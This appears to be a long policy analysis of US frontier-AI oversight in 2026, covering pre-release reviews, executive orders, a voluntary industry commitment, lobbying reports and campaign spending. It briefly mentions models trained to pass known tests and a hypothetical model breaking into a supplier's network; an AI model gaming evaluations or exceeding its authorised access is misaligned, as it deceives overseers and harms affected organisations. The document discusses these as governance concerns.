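A developer may prefer a review of fixed length to unpredictable delays. Suppose the choice is between a review that always takes 10 days and a system that holds up one launch in five for 50 days and lets the others go ahead at once. The average delay is 10 days under both. With the fixed review, the developer can give customers a launch date, book computing capacity and time its advertising. Under the other system, neither the developer nor a hospital or bank that builds on its models can safely commit to a date. In the worst case, the developer is also the only company held up while its competitors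 launch.

Published rules also give a company a basis for arguing its case. If a rule requires a model to resist a certain set of attacks, Northfield can test for them, fix what it finds and show officials the results. In June, Anthropic had to guess at the concern from a letter that didn't explain it. Just Security asked Commerce to publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. It added that an administration unwilling to consider broader safety rules may be left with only one-off private orders. The lack of a general rule helped make the June directive so blunt, which is uncomfortable for people who oppose regulation.

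*Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the newsletter of the online AI course provider DeepLearning.AI, questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, because regulatory capture could let only a few models through. It argues that any intervention should follow a "predictable process" so that companies know what standards to meet. It also warns that cutting foreigners off from American models gives their governments a strong incentive to develop their own.

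The August 4 White House meeting was partly a response to this. Nolan describes it as an attempt to end the confusion over frontier models. The companies that attended received a procedure, but other companies couldn't read it, and nothing is known to prevent officials from departing from it.

The heads of the three leading developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, later went further and each published a plan for regulating frontier models within five weeks of one another. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that their diagnoses nearly matched but that they disagreed about how much power Washington should hold. Their agreement on the need for rules means little while that remains unsettled, because the main difference between a duty to notify and a licence is whether officials can block a launch.

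A fixed procedure has its own drawbacks. Developers can train models to pass a known test, and models' hacking abilities change faster than agencies rewrite rules. Large companies cope with procedures better than small ones. Officials who wanted to keep their discretion could point out that no procedure written in May would have anticipated the jailbreak that worried them in June.

#### Why a company might keep quiet

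Developers depend on the government for several things. The Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models, also houses CAISI and decides on export licences for advanced chips. Other agencies are large customers. A company that publicly attacks one decision can't be sure that its next request, even an unrelated one, will get a neutral hearing. Retaliation is also hard to prove when a decision comes in a private letter that gives no reasons.

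The worry is greater because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Just Security noted that some people suspected the June directive singled the company out for that reason. There is no proof of this, and the jailbreak report is enough to explain the directive. But merely thinking it possible is enough to make other developers more careful about what they say.

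There is little direct evidence that companies are afraid to complain, as one would expect, because those that are don't usually say so. Anthropic did complain. It called the directive a misunderstanding and criticised the process within hours, and it had its models back less than three weeks later. But it had already fallen out with part of the administration, so it had less goodwill to lose than OpenAI or Google.

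### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*) or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Duball sees it as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

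Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
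3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The document says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. It creates no new regulatory requirement, but Trump told reporters it was morally binding.

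None of the four points, as Mascellino reports them, gives the government access to a model before release or requires the developer to notify it in advance. The outside check comes from an auditor who reports to the company's board. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, which it might do largely from records and interviews, while government testers at CAISI try to break the model itself.

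The commitment is, however, broader than the August framework in two respects. Monitoring starts during training, so it covers a dangerous model that the company uses internally for months, which a review close to release would miss. The reported points also contain no exemption for open-weight models, which matters for Meta and Nvidia. In both cases the company still checks itself, with help from an auditor whose independence the reported terms don't define.

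Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the joint commitment in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. One attraction for developers is that they keep control over the timing of their releases if the commitment becomes the accepted standard. However, it does not limit the government's other powers, so a signatory could still receive a letter like the one Anthropic received.

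#### How a voluntary promise can create legal risk

A promise may have legal consequences even if no regulator can enforce it directly. American law generally lets a company decide whether to hire an outside auditor for its models, but a company that falsely tells the public it has one may have deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers under state consumer-protection laws. Investors can sue over false statements that affected the share price.

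Suppose Northfield signs the commitment and advertises it to hospitals. A year later, one of its models breaks into a supplier's network, and a state attorney general finds that the external audit never took place. Northfield has broken no AI law, but it could still face a claim that hospitals bought its product because of a false statement. A competitor that had neither signed nor advertised the commitment would be safer from such a claim, even if its controls were worse. The claim would also be harder to make if Northfield had promised only to work towards an audit, so companies have a reason to keep such promises vague.

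*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that their commitments are consistent with their statements to Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, and with their duties under state and local law. The firm wrote two weeks after elections that gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. It expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas, including questions about how companies test their models before release. A subpoena could reveal private details of these arrangements, such as emails about what officials asked for before a launch and what the company agreed to.

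## Private lobbying on an executive order

Reporters have relied mostly on anonymous sources to reconstruct the lobbying on the June order. An executive order leaves almost no public record until the president signs it, which favours companies that already know people in the White House.

### How an order differs from a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to publish draft rules, take comments and explain their final choice. A company can sue if an agency ignores a serious objection, or if the final rule includes a change nobody could have foreseen from the proposal. These requirements don't bind the president, because the Supreme Court decided in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the act. White House staff can show a draft executive order to anyone they like, or to nobody, and only the president has to sign it.

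Suppose an agency proposed a rule giving the government 90 days with each covered model. Northfield would see the proposal on the same day as its rivals and might have 60 days to comment. If a rival then persuaded the head of the agency by phone to cut the period to 14 days, the agency would still have to defend the shorter period in writing, and perhaps in court. If the policy were an executive order instead, the rival could get the same cut on the morning of the signing, and Northfield might never find out why.

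A company that wants to change an order first needs to see it, or at least hear what is in it. Without knowing the contents, Northfield can tell officials that it dislikes delays, but it can't ask them to replace "90" with "14". Allies inside the White House also help. Several offices may revise a draft before it reaches the president, and an aide in one of them can suggest wording in a meeting that no company attends.

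Direct contact with the president matters most at the end of negotiations, because he can overrule everyone who negotiated the text. It works better for stopping an order than for amending one. A single doubt can be enough for him to postpone the signing, whereas changing a number in the text requires someone to redraft the clause and get the other offices to accept it. Decisions won this way are also easy to reverse, since the president can change his mind a week later and the losing side can lobby him again.

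### The briefings of April and May

In the last week of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about the security risks of advanced models, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and the other with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites two anonymous sources for the meetings, who also described a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. The same week, officials told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about early plans for vetting new models in general. According to a New York Times report that Axios summarised, the order then being considered would have created a working group of officials and technology executives to design the oversight.

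Officials also considered stricter versions than the one Trump later declined to sign. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported that an earlier draft would have required early government access to new models, and that some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. By May 8 the administration was preparing a draft that did not require approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). By May 20 Mitchell's sources described the review as voluntary. The change from required to voluntary review mattered more to developers than any later cut in the number of days, but it is unclear who brought it about. Companies may have argued for it, or officials who disliked regulation may have secured it without their help.

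The White House was open about consulting the companies. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston told Mitchell on the record that the cyber director's office was in "constant communication with frontier labs" and that any solution would be "a compilation of their collaboration". Politico had reported doubts about the technical skills of the office's head, Sean Cairncross, and Huston responded by citing praise from Jason Kwon of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Such praise is easy to give and may earn a company goodwill with the official in charge of the draft, though there is no sign that either company got anything in return.

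On Tuesday, May 19, Cairncross's office briefed a wider group. The Information reported that it included OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI, a developer of open models, along with cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks. *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) reported that industry officials began receiving details that night. The White House planned the signing for Thursday afternoon, so a company that learned the terms on Tuesday night had less than two days to object. OpenAI and Anthropic had more warning because they were already in talks with the White House. The public could not read the draft until outlets including Axios (2026) published it, after Trump had declined to sign it.

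Industry officials had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14, according to three people cited in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). One person said they also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. This is surprising because developers have good reasons to prefer CAISI, though a company that expected the intelligence agencies to get involved anyway might still have wanted to deal with them directly. The summary that officials shared on Tuesday already gave the NSA the final say on which models the order covered, so the administration had either accepted the request by then or planned this itself. The claim that industry wanted the intelligence agencies to lead comes from one anonymous source and names no company, so it doesn't show what any particular developer wanted.

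### Divisions among developers

OpenAI supported the draft, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. The week before the planned signing, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, publicly told reporters that OpenAI wanted to innovate "in concert with the government", without committing to a specific number of days. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, says Anthropic also supported voluntary vetting. After the signing in June, Anthropic publicly called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI" and offered to help carry it out.

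Press accounts described Meta and xAI as the opponents because their chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, had spoken to Trump. But xAI had agreed two weeks earlier to let CAISI test its models, so it evidently accepted some government testing. Google's and Microsoft's positions on the May draft are less clear.

The companies' circumstances may explain part of the split. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with government testers since 2024, and their models were the most likely to exceed a hacking threshold. They could expect some kind of review whether or not Trump signed the order, but if he did, their rivals would at least receive the same request. A developer whose models were weaker at hacking had less reason to want a review system.

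### Divisions in the White House

The Next Web (2026) reported that a stricter version of the order had stalled because the Commerce Department, security officials and aides sympathetic to the industry were competing for control. Commerce wanted CAISI to keep leading the testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted responsibility for testing themselves, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Kahn. Kahn adds that CAISI's experts don't necessarily have access to classified information or the security agencies' cyber skills. Semafor's sources said the industry's allies included officials at the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy, and members of Vice President Vance's staff.

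Even the council's leaders seemed to disagree. Its director, Kevin Hassett, suggested in May that the administration would license models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A source told Axios that his deputy, Ryan Baasch, pushed for language ruling out licensing. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked Hassett publicly on May 6, writing that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Wiles later helped revive the order, which contained no licensing and so was consistent with her rebuke.

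Some of Trump's supporters wanted the order to go much further. In the week of the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives published an open letter, organised by the conservative group Humans First, urging Trump to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, 79% also favoured government testing before release, and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. Neither version of the order made testing compulsory or let the government block releases.

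### The cancelled signing

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. Officials canceled it about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

David Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in late March but still had access to the drafting. Cairncross, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the staff secretary Will Scharf briefed him that week. According to the Washington Post's account, republished as *Silicon override* (2026), Sacks told them he could live with the order but wanted a shorter window. On Wednesday night he began raising objections. On Thursday morning he called Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", and "derailed it", according to a senior White House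 official.

Besides the risk of losing ground to China, Sacks raised three objections. One was that reviews could hold up small updates to existing models. Officials replied that 90 days was only a maximum and that minor updates would not wait. An update to a model that already exceeds the hacking threshold would probably exceed it too, however, and the draft lacked the rule it would have needed to tell minor updates from new models.

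He also feared that voluntary review would become compulsory in practice, despite the clause against licensing. The administration's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June gave this fear some support, though Commerce would have had its export powers without Trump's order.

His remaining objection was that a future administration could abuse the system. Officials pointed out that the order would not bind future presidents, but a later president could keep the system and make it harsher. Still, stopping the order offered little protection, because a president who wanted stricter rules could write a new order, as Biden had done in 2023.

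Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker". A source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation". Four people told Cai and colleagues that attendance also played a part, because several chief executives could not come at such short notice and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were going to send more junior people. These explanations are compatible, since Trump would have needed little persuading if he already disliked the order and some of the most famous guests were not coming to the ceremony.

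### The disputed phone calls

The Post's article opened by reporting that last-minute calls with industry leaders and Sacks helped persuade Trump not to sign. It gave Musk and Zuckerberg as two of those leaders and cited three anonymous people for what they had told him, which was that the vetting system could hold back the technology. Musk called the report false. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* carries his denial along with Meta's. The accounts differ mainly on when the calls took place:

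| Account | When Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | No source given for the timing |
| *Silicon override* | Thursday afternoon | One anonymous person |
| Semafor | No time given | Anonymous people |
| Musk | After Trump declined to sign | Musk's own public statement |
| Meta | After Trump dropped the order | The company's statement about Zuckerberg |

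Trump announced the postponement on Thursday morning, so calls that afternoon could not have caused it. The detailed timing in the Post's account therefore fits the denials better than the account's opening does. The Post's source added that after the calls Trump told his staff the order could not move forward, so Musk and Zuckerberg may have strengthened a decision he had already made. Only the Axios timing directly contradicts the two denials.

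Musk also wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order. If so, he could not have asked for particular changes, but he could have warned Trump against vetting in general. He and Meta had an obvious interest in denying that they had stopped a popular safety measure. The anonymous officials also had an interest, because some of them had worked on the order and Sacks had surprised them.

The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* credits both the Post and Politico with the claim that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks took their concerns to Trump. But the Politico article, by Cai and colleagues, identifies only Sacks as a caller and mentions opposition from other, unnamed industry leaders, so repetition made the story look better established than it was.

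Sacks's own call is better supported. A senior White House official and two other people described his conversation with Trump to Politico, and a senior administration official gave the Post a similar account. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. The same officials may have spoken to both papers, so there may be fewer independent sources than there appear to be. White House phone records could show when all the calls took place, but the public cannot request them until at least five years after Trump leaves office.

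### How the order came back

Frazier, who had earlier helped propose a review lasting a few weeks, wrote with Rozenshtein on May 26 that the episode showed there was no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI. They thought the order's opponents had gained little, because officials could still seek access privately on terms that changed from case to case. Trump signed the order a week later, but the directive against Anthropic followed ten days after that, before the agencies had finished the framework that was supposed to provide stable terms.

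Wiles led the revival with Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. The fullest account is WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which relies on two officials and other unnamed people. According to one person, Bessent wanted an order partly because he hoped to discuss a similar framework with China, and those talks had to wait until the administration had settled its own policy.

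Developers also helped to bring the order back. Executives at several of the largest AI companies, whom WIRED doesn't name, told the administration that their models were only getting more powerful and that the administration could not put off an order forever. Some of them may have wanted a shorter window in May, since a company can dislike 90 days and still prefer an order to none.

Officials worked through the weekend before a high-level meeting on Monday, June 1. Wiles and Bessent attended, and Sacks joined by phone. His participation probably made another surprise objection less likely, because he could raise complaints while the people who had written the text were there to answer them. Trump approved the order that night after concluding that enough of the industry would accept 30 days. Aides wrote the final language on Tuesday morning, while industry sources were still telling Axios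 that negotiations were continuing, and Trump signed the order that day.

The source who credited Sacks with the shorter window also said he kept the framework voluntary and limited it to advanced models. Both features were already in the May draft, as was the licensing clause that he and Baasch had pushed for. He may have won both before May 21, or defended them in the second round against officials who wanted compulsory review. The Associated Press, in a report that Fortune carried, noted that the 30-day period was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

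### Consultation on the August framework

The June order told the agencies to design the framework with AI developers but left the choice of developers to the agencies. In July the National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Politico, dates the edits to late July, days before the August 1 deadline.

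The three companies agreed on edits first, which made it harder for officials to use one company's position against another's. They also had to leave out anything they disagreed on. Officials therefore heard the shared requests of three developers of leading closed models. A developer of open models or a smaller company might have asked for different changes.

One of their requests concerned A/B testing, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) relays Politico's report that the three companies jointly made the request and the White House accepted it. Developers can use such tests to try out models they haven't launched. If Northfield showed three candidate models to a small share of its users and each test counted as a release, it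 might have to offer the government up to 30 days with all three, even though it meant to launch only one. An exemption would avoid that, but a broad one would also let a company give many people access to a powerful model before any review. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell how broad the accepted wording is.

Reports conflict on how much of the framework companies had seen by August 4. On the morning of the White House meetings, Semafor reported that firms including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework. Axios had reported the day before that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. The reports could both be right if Semafor's sources meant the finished version. In that case, the three companies would have known roughly what to expect, while Meta may have been seeing the terms for the first time.

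Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft reportedly attended the August 4 briefing. "A variety of smaller companies" also attended, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, although officials may have left most small firms out.

The newcomers that first saw the terms on August 4 may still have been able to propose changes, though they had missed the round in which the other three companies submitted theirs. The White House had announced that the framework was complete, but Forlini's sources described the meeting as a review of the current draft. Published accounts of the meeting describe what officials told the companies but give no specific changes that any company requested there.

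## Public comments, lobbying disclosures and campaign money

The edits that three companies made to the August framework are still private, but other attempts to influence the rules leave public records. People who comment on a proposed rule usually specify the change they want. Lobbying and election reports mostly list names and sums of money, so they are much less useful for working out who wanted what.

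### How an agency makes a rule

Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the normal way for a federal agency to turn a power it has from Congress into a binding rule:

1. The agency drafts the rule. White House reviewers usually see important drafts before the public does.
2. It publishes the draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its reasons, its legal basis and a deadline for comments.
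3. Anyone can comment. The agency collects the comments in a public file called a docket, though companies can keep business secrets out of the public version.
4. The agency reads the comments and decides whether to keep, change or drop the proposal.
5. If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule and answers the main objections. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later, and people it harms can challenge it in court.

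### The 2024 reporting proposal

In 2024, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, got as far as collecting comments on a proposed rule about frontier models. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had directed the department to gather information on the most powerful models under the Defense Production Act. BIS sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024, and on September 11 it proposed making this reporting regular. The public had 30 days to comment on the proposal (Federal Register, 2024).

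A company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or to acquire a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, its security measures, who held the model's parameters, and the results of any red-team tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer.

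BIS asked only for information, not for access to the model or a delay to its release, so this was a duty to notify rather than a licensing requirement.

If Northfield had planned to start a large enough training run on September 1, the 2024 proposal would have required it to tell BIS by April 15, because the April notice covered plans up to October 15. Officials would have known about the model four and a half months before training began. Under the June order, they might first see a model 30 days before the trusted partners do. The 2024 proposal would also have covered a model that Northfield used only internally, because the reporting requirement did not depend on a release date.

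### What commenters asked for

Trade associations objected mainly to the frequency of the reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), whose members include Google and Meta, supported the aim of safe and reliable models and asked for reports once or twice a year. The software industry's association (SIIA, 2024) wrote that quarterly reports would impose "significant operational burdens" on developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that BIS hadn't justified quarterly reporting and recommended annual reports.

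BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If all 15 had to report, each would spend about 83 hours a quarter, or two weeks of one person's time. If only five did, each would spend 250 hours a quarter. Either burden looks small for a company that can afford such a training run. BIS may have guessed too low, though, because lawyers and security staff would want to check every answer before it went to the government.

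The reporting frequency mattered, and CCIA's two alternatives would have had quite different results. Suppose Northfield decided in February to train a model from August to November. BIS would have heard about it in April with quarterly reports, in July with reports every January and July, and the following January, after training was over, with one report each January. Annual reporting would therefore have removed much of the advance notice unless BIS also extended the six-month planning period.

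Other groups wanted BIS to collect more information. IAPS, a think tank, feared that quarterly reports could miss sudden breakthroughs. It proposed that BIS also request reports between quarters and set up a voluntary reporting channel for individual employees and outsiders. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked in its *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for quarterly reports with more information on test results and safety practices, and for a confidential way for workers to report concerns.

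In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, asked BIS to adjust the reporting requirements for open-source models so they would not be disadvantaged. Almost two years later, the August framework excluded such models altogether. There is no evidence that this comment influenced the exclusion.

### What became of the proposal

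BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, 101 days after comments closed, and it did not issue one afterward. Three days later, a new order required agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The reporting duty was dropped entirely, which was more than the trade associations had asked for. This happened because of the election, and their comments played no visible part.

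The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. Such a statute would have stayed in force after the change of president unless Congress repealed it. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which allowed the government to collect this information but did not require a new administration to do so.

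### Written submissions since 2025

On February 6, 2025, the Trump administration published a request for information seeking ideas for an AI Action Plan, with a deadline of March 15. A request for information comes without a draft rule, so officials needn't answer the objections they receive. Companies can also submit a general wish list, which makes it harder to tell what they would accept.

Anthropic submitted its recommendations on March 6, 2025. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, and to build up its capacity to test American and foreign models for national security risks. It also asked for classified and unclassified channels between developers and the intelligence agencies.

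A week later, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which developers would work with the federal government and get relief from state AI laws in return. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and it warned against disclosure requirements broad enough to reveal trade secrets or help adversaries. Meta mainly argued for open models.

These positions were compatible with voluntary testing, but the companies valued it for different reasons. Anthropic saw it as a way to find dangerous capabilities, while OpenAI also saw cooperation as something it could trade for preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. The July 2025 Action Plan gave CAISI a leading role in evaluating frontier models with their developers, but did not make the evaluations compulsory.

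Some positions had changed by June 2026. Anthropic, which had asked for better testing in March 2025, now also wanted Congress to let the government stop unsafe releases under a fair procedure. OpenAI welcomed the June order for bringing developers and agencies closer together, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, was due at the White House the day after the signing to share his own oversight proposals. He also planned to meet the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats.

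Neither the June order nor the August framework went through a public comment period. Companies' requests about the notice window are therefore harder to document than the trade associations' requests about quarterly reports two years earlier, even though the window attracted far more attention.

### What a lobbying report contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that employ lobbyists must file a report every quarter. They estimate their spending to the nearest $10,000 and list the subjects they lobbied on, the parts of government they contacted and the names of their lobbyists. They don't have to disclose which side they took, what wording they asked for or when any meeting took place.

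Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, a detailed example, lists 25 subjects under its main heading, including export controls, AI oversight and the renewal of the Defense Production Act, which was the legal basis of the 2024 reporting proposal. The filing shows that Anthropic discussed the act with officials or Congress, but not whether it wanted the government to have more or less power to demand reports. It doesn't name pre-release testing or the June order, though phrases such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" could cover both.

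In the previous quarter, January to March, Anthropic (2026) listed contacts with both houses of Congress and the White House. In the next quarter it added the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Commerce imposed the export controls on Fable 5 that quarter, and the Treasury was helping to design the access procedure, so the new contacts fit both events. Anthropic also added cybersecurity to its listed subjects. Even so, a reader could not tell from these changes whether Anthropic had asked for a shorter notice window.

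OpenAI gave even less detail in the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), describing its lobbying on computer-industry issues in the last quarter of 2025 as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright".

Filers can be more specific. At least one other organisation listed Executive Order 14409 by number and title in a 2026 report, and another listed funding for CAISI and a law to make it permanent. Anthropic gave the docket number of an export-control rule. But the law doesn't require filers to state their position, so even a report that lists the June order doesn't show whether the filer wanted 14 days, 30 or 90.

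#### Contacts that the reports can miss

The legal definition of a lobbyist leaves out many people who influence policy. It covers only people who make more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over three months, spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying. The calls that Musk and Zuckerberg made to Trump in May would not by themselves require either man to be listed as a lobbyist.

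The law also exempts comments on Federal Register notices and written answers to an official's request for specific information. If the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their edits to the August framework, those edits may not have counted as lobbying contacts. This might explain why Anthropic didn't list the Office of the National Cyber Director, which was consulting developers that spring, though the company may have included it under "White House Office".

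Some industry figures have access to government through formal positions. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) cites the White House's AI advisory council, whose members include Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, presents these appointments as something the industry bought. The appointments are public, but the evidence that spending led to them is mostly their timing.

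### How much the developers spent

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The 2025 totals for Meta, Google and Microsoft are Bloomberg figures from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), and Anthropic's is the sum of the amounts in the quarterly reports that LegiList collects. The 2026 figures are from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except for Anthropic's, which is from Issue One because its figure is more precise.

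| Developer | 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change from the average quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 5.99 | −9% |
| Google | 13.10 | 3.57 | +9% |
| Microsoft | 9.36 | 2.69 | +15% |
| Anthropic | 3.13 | 1.97 | +152% |
| OpenAI | about 3.0 | 1.2 | about +60% |

OpenAI's 2025 total is an estimate. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that it spent $1.81 million in the second half of that year. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's spending nearly doubled to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, so it must have spent somewhat more than $1.1 million in the first half of 2025. xAI's spending is harder to determine from company totals. X, the social network in the same group, spent $190,000 from April to June.

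Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending was growing fast from a low base. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported record spending by both companies from January to March, before Anthropic announced Mythos and the May draft leaked. The June order therefore can't explain the whole increase. Anthropic was already in its dispute with the Pentagon, and it listed military procurement among its lobbying subjects that quarter.

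The latest figures, for July to September, are less complete. Meta spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), almost the same as the $5.8 million it spent in the same months a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

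POGO, a watchdog group, seems to count differently from Issue One. Its percentage implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million from April to June, but Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that an organisation's own total should already include those fees. In the first quarter, for example, OpenAI reported $1.02 million, and the Revolving Door Project lists payments of $150,000 and $80,000 to two firms. Counting those payments twice would raise OpenAI's total by 23%.

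Totals for the larger companies also vary by source. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Raw Story cites a 2025 total of $16.62 million from Issue One, while Bloomberg gives $13.10 million. Comparisons between companies are most reliable when all the totals come from one source.

Trade associations report their lobbying spending separately. TechNet spent $440,000 from April to June, and NetChoice spent $60,000. These amounts are small, but an association lets a company object to a rule without putting its own name on the objection.

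#### What the totals can and can't show

A company reports a single total for everything it lobbies on. Meta's $5.99 million covers lobbying on children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency, so it should not be treated as money spent on model testing. Industry totals have the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, but data centres alone could account for a large share of it.

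The amounts are also a poor guide to how much a company cares about a particular rule. If a 60-day delay cost Northfield $10 million a day, it would lose $600 million. An extra $2 million of lobbying would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the delay by a third of a percentage point. A company might therefore spend that much even with little hope of success. It might also get the same result from one phone call, at no cost.

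### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

An ordinary political action committee (PAC) collects limited donations and can give candidates limited amounts. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts, including company money, as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. "Dark money" groups spend on elections without disclosing their donors.

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors. The figure dates from September 29, five weeks before the election, so the final total was probably higher.

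The money went to groups with opposing aims. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose founding backers include OpenAI president Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) quotes the company as calling for "flexible regulation". The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because one is a planned budget and the other a single donation. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections.

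Anthropic also has an ordinary PAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that AnthroPAC gives to both parties and is funded by voluntary employee donations, limited to $5,000 per employee a year. The company's one donation to Public First, $20 million, equals the yearly maximum from 4,000 employees.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic's $20 million is a clear exception, though Leading the Future's budget suggests that opponents of stricter rules had more to spend. Democrats won both houses, but Leading the Future and Public First each supported candidates from both parties, so the result doesn't show which side used its money better.

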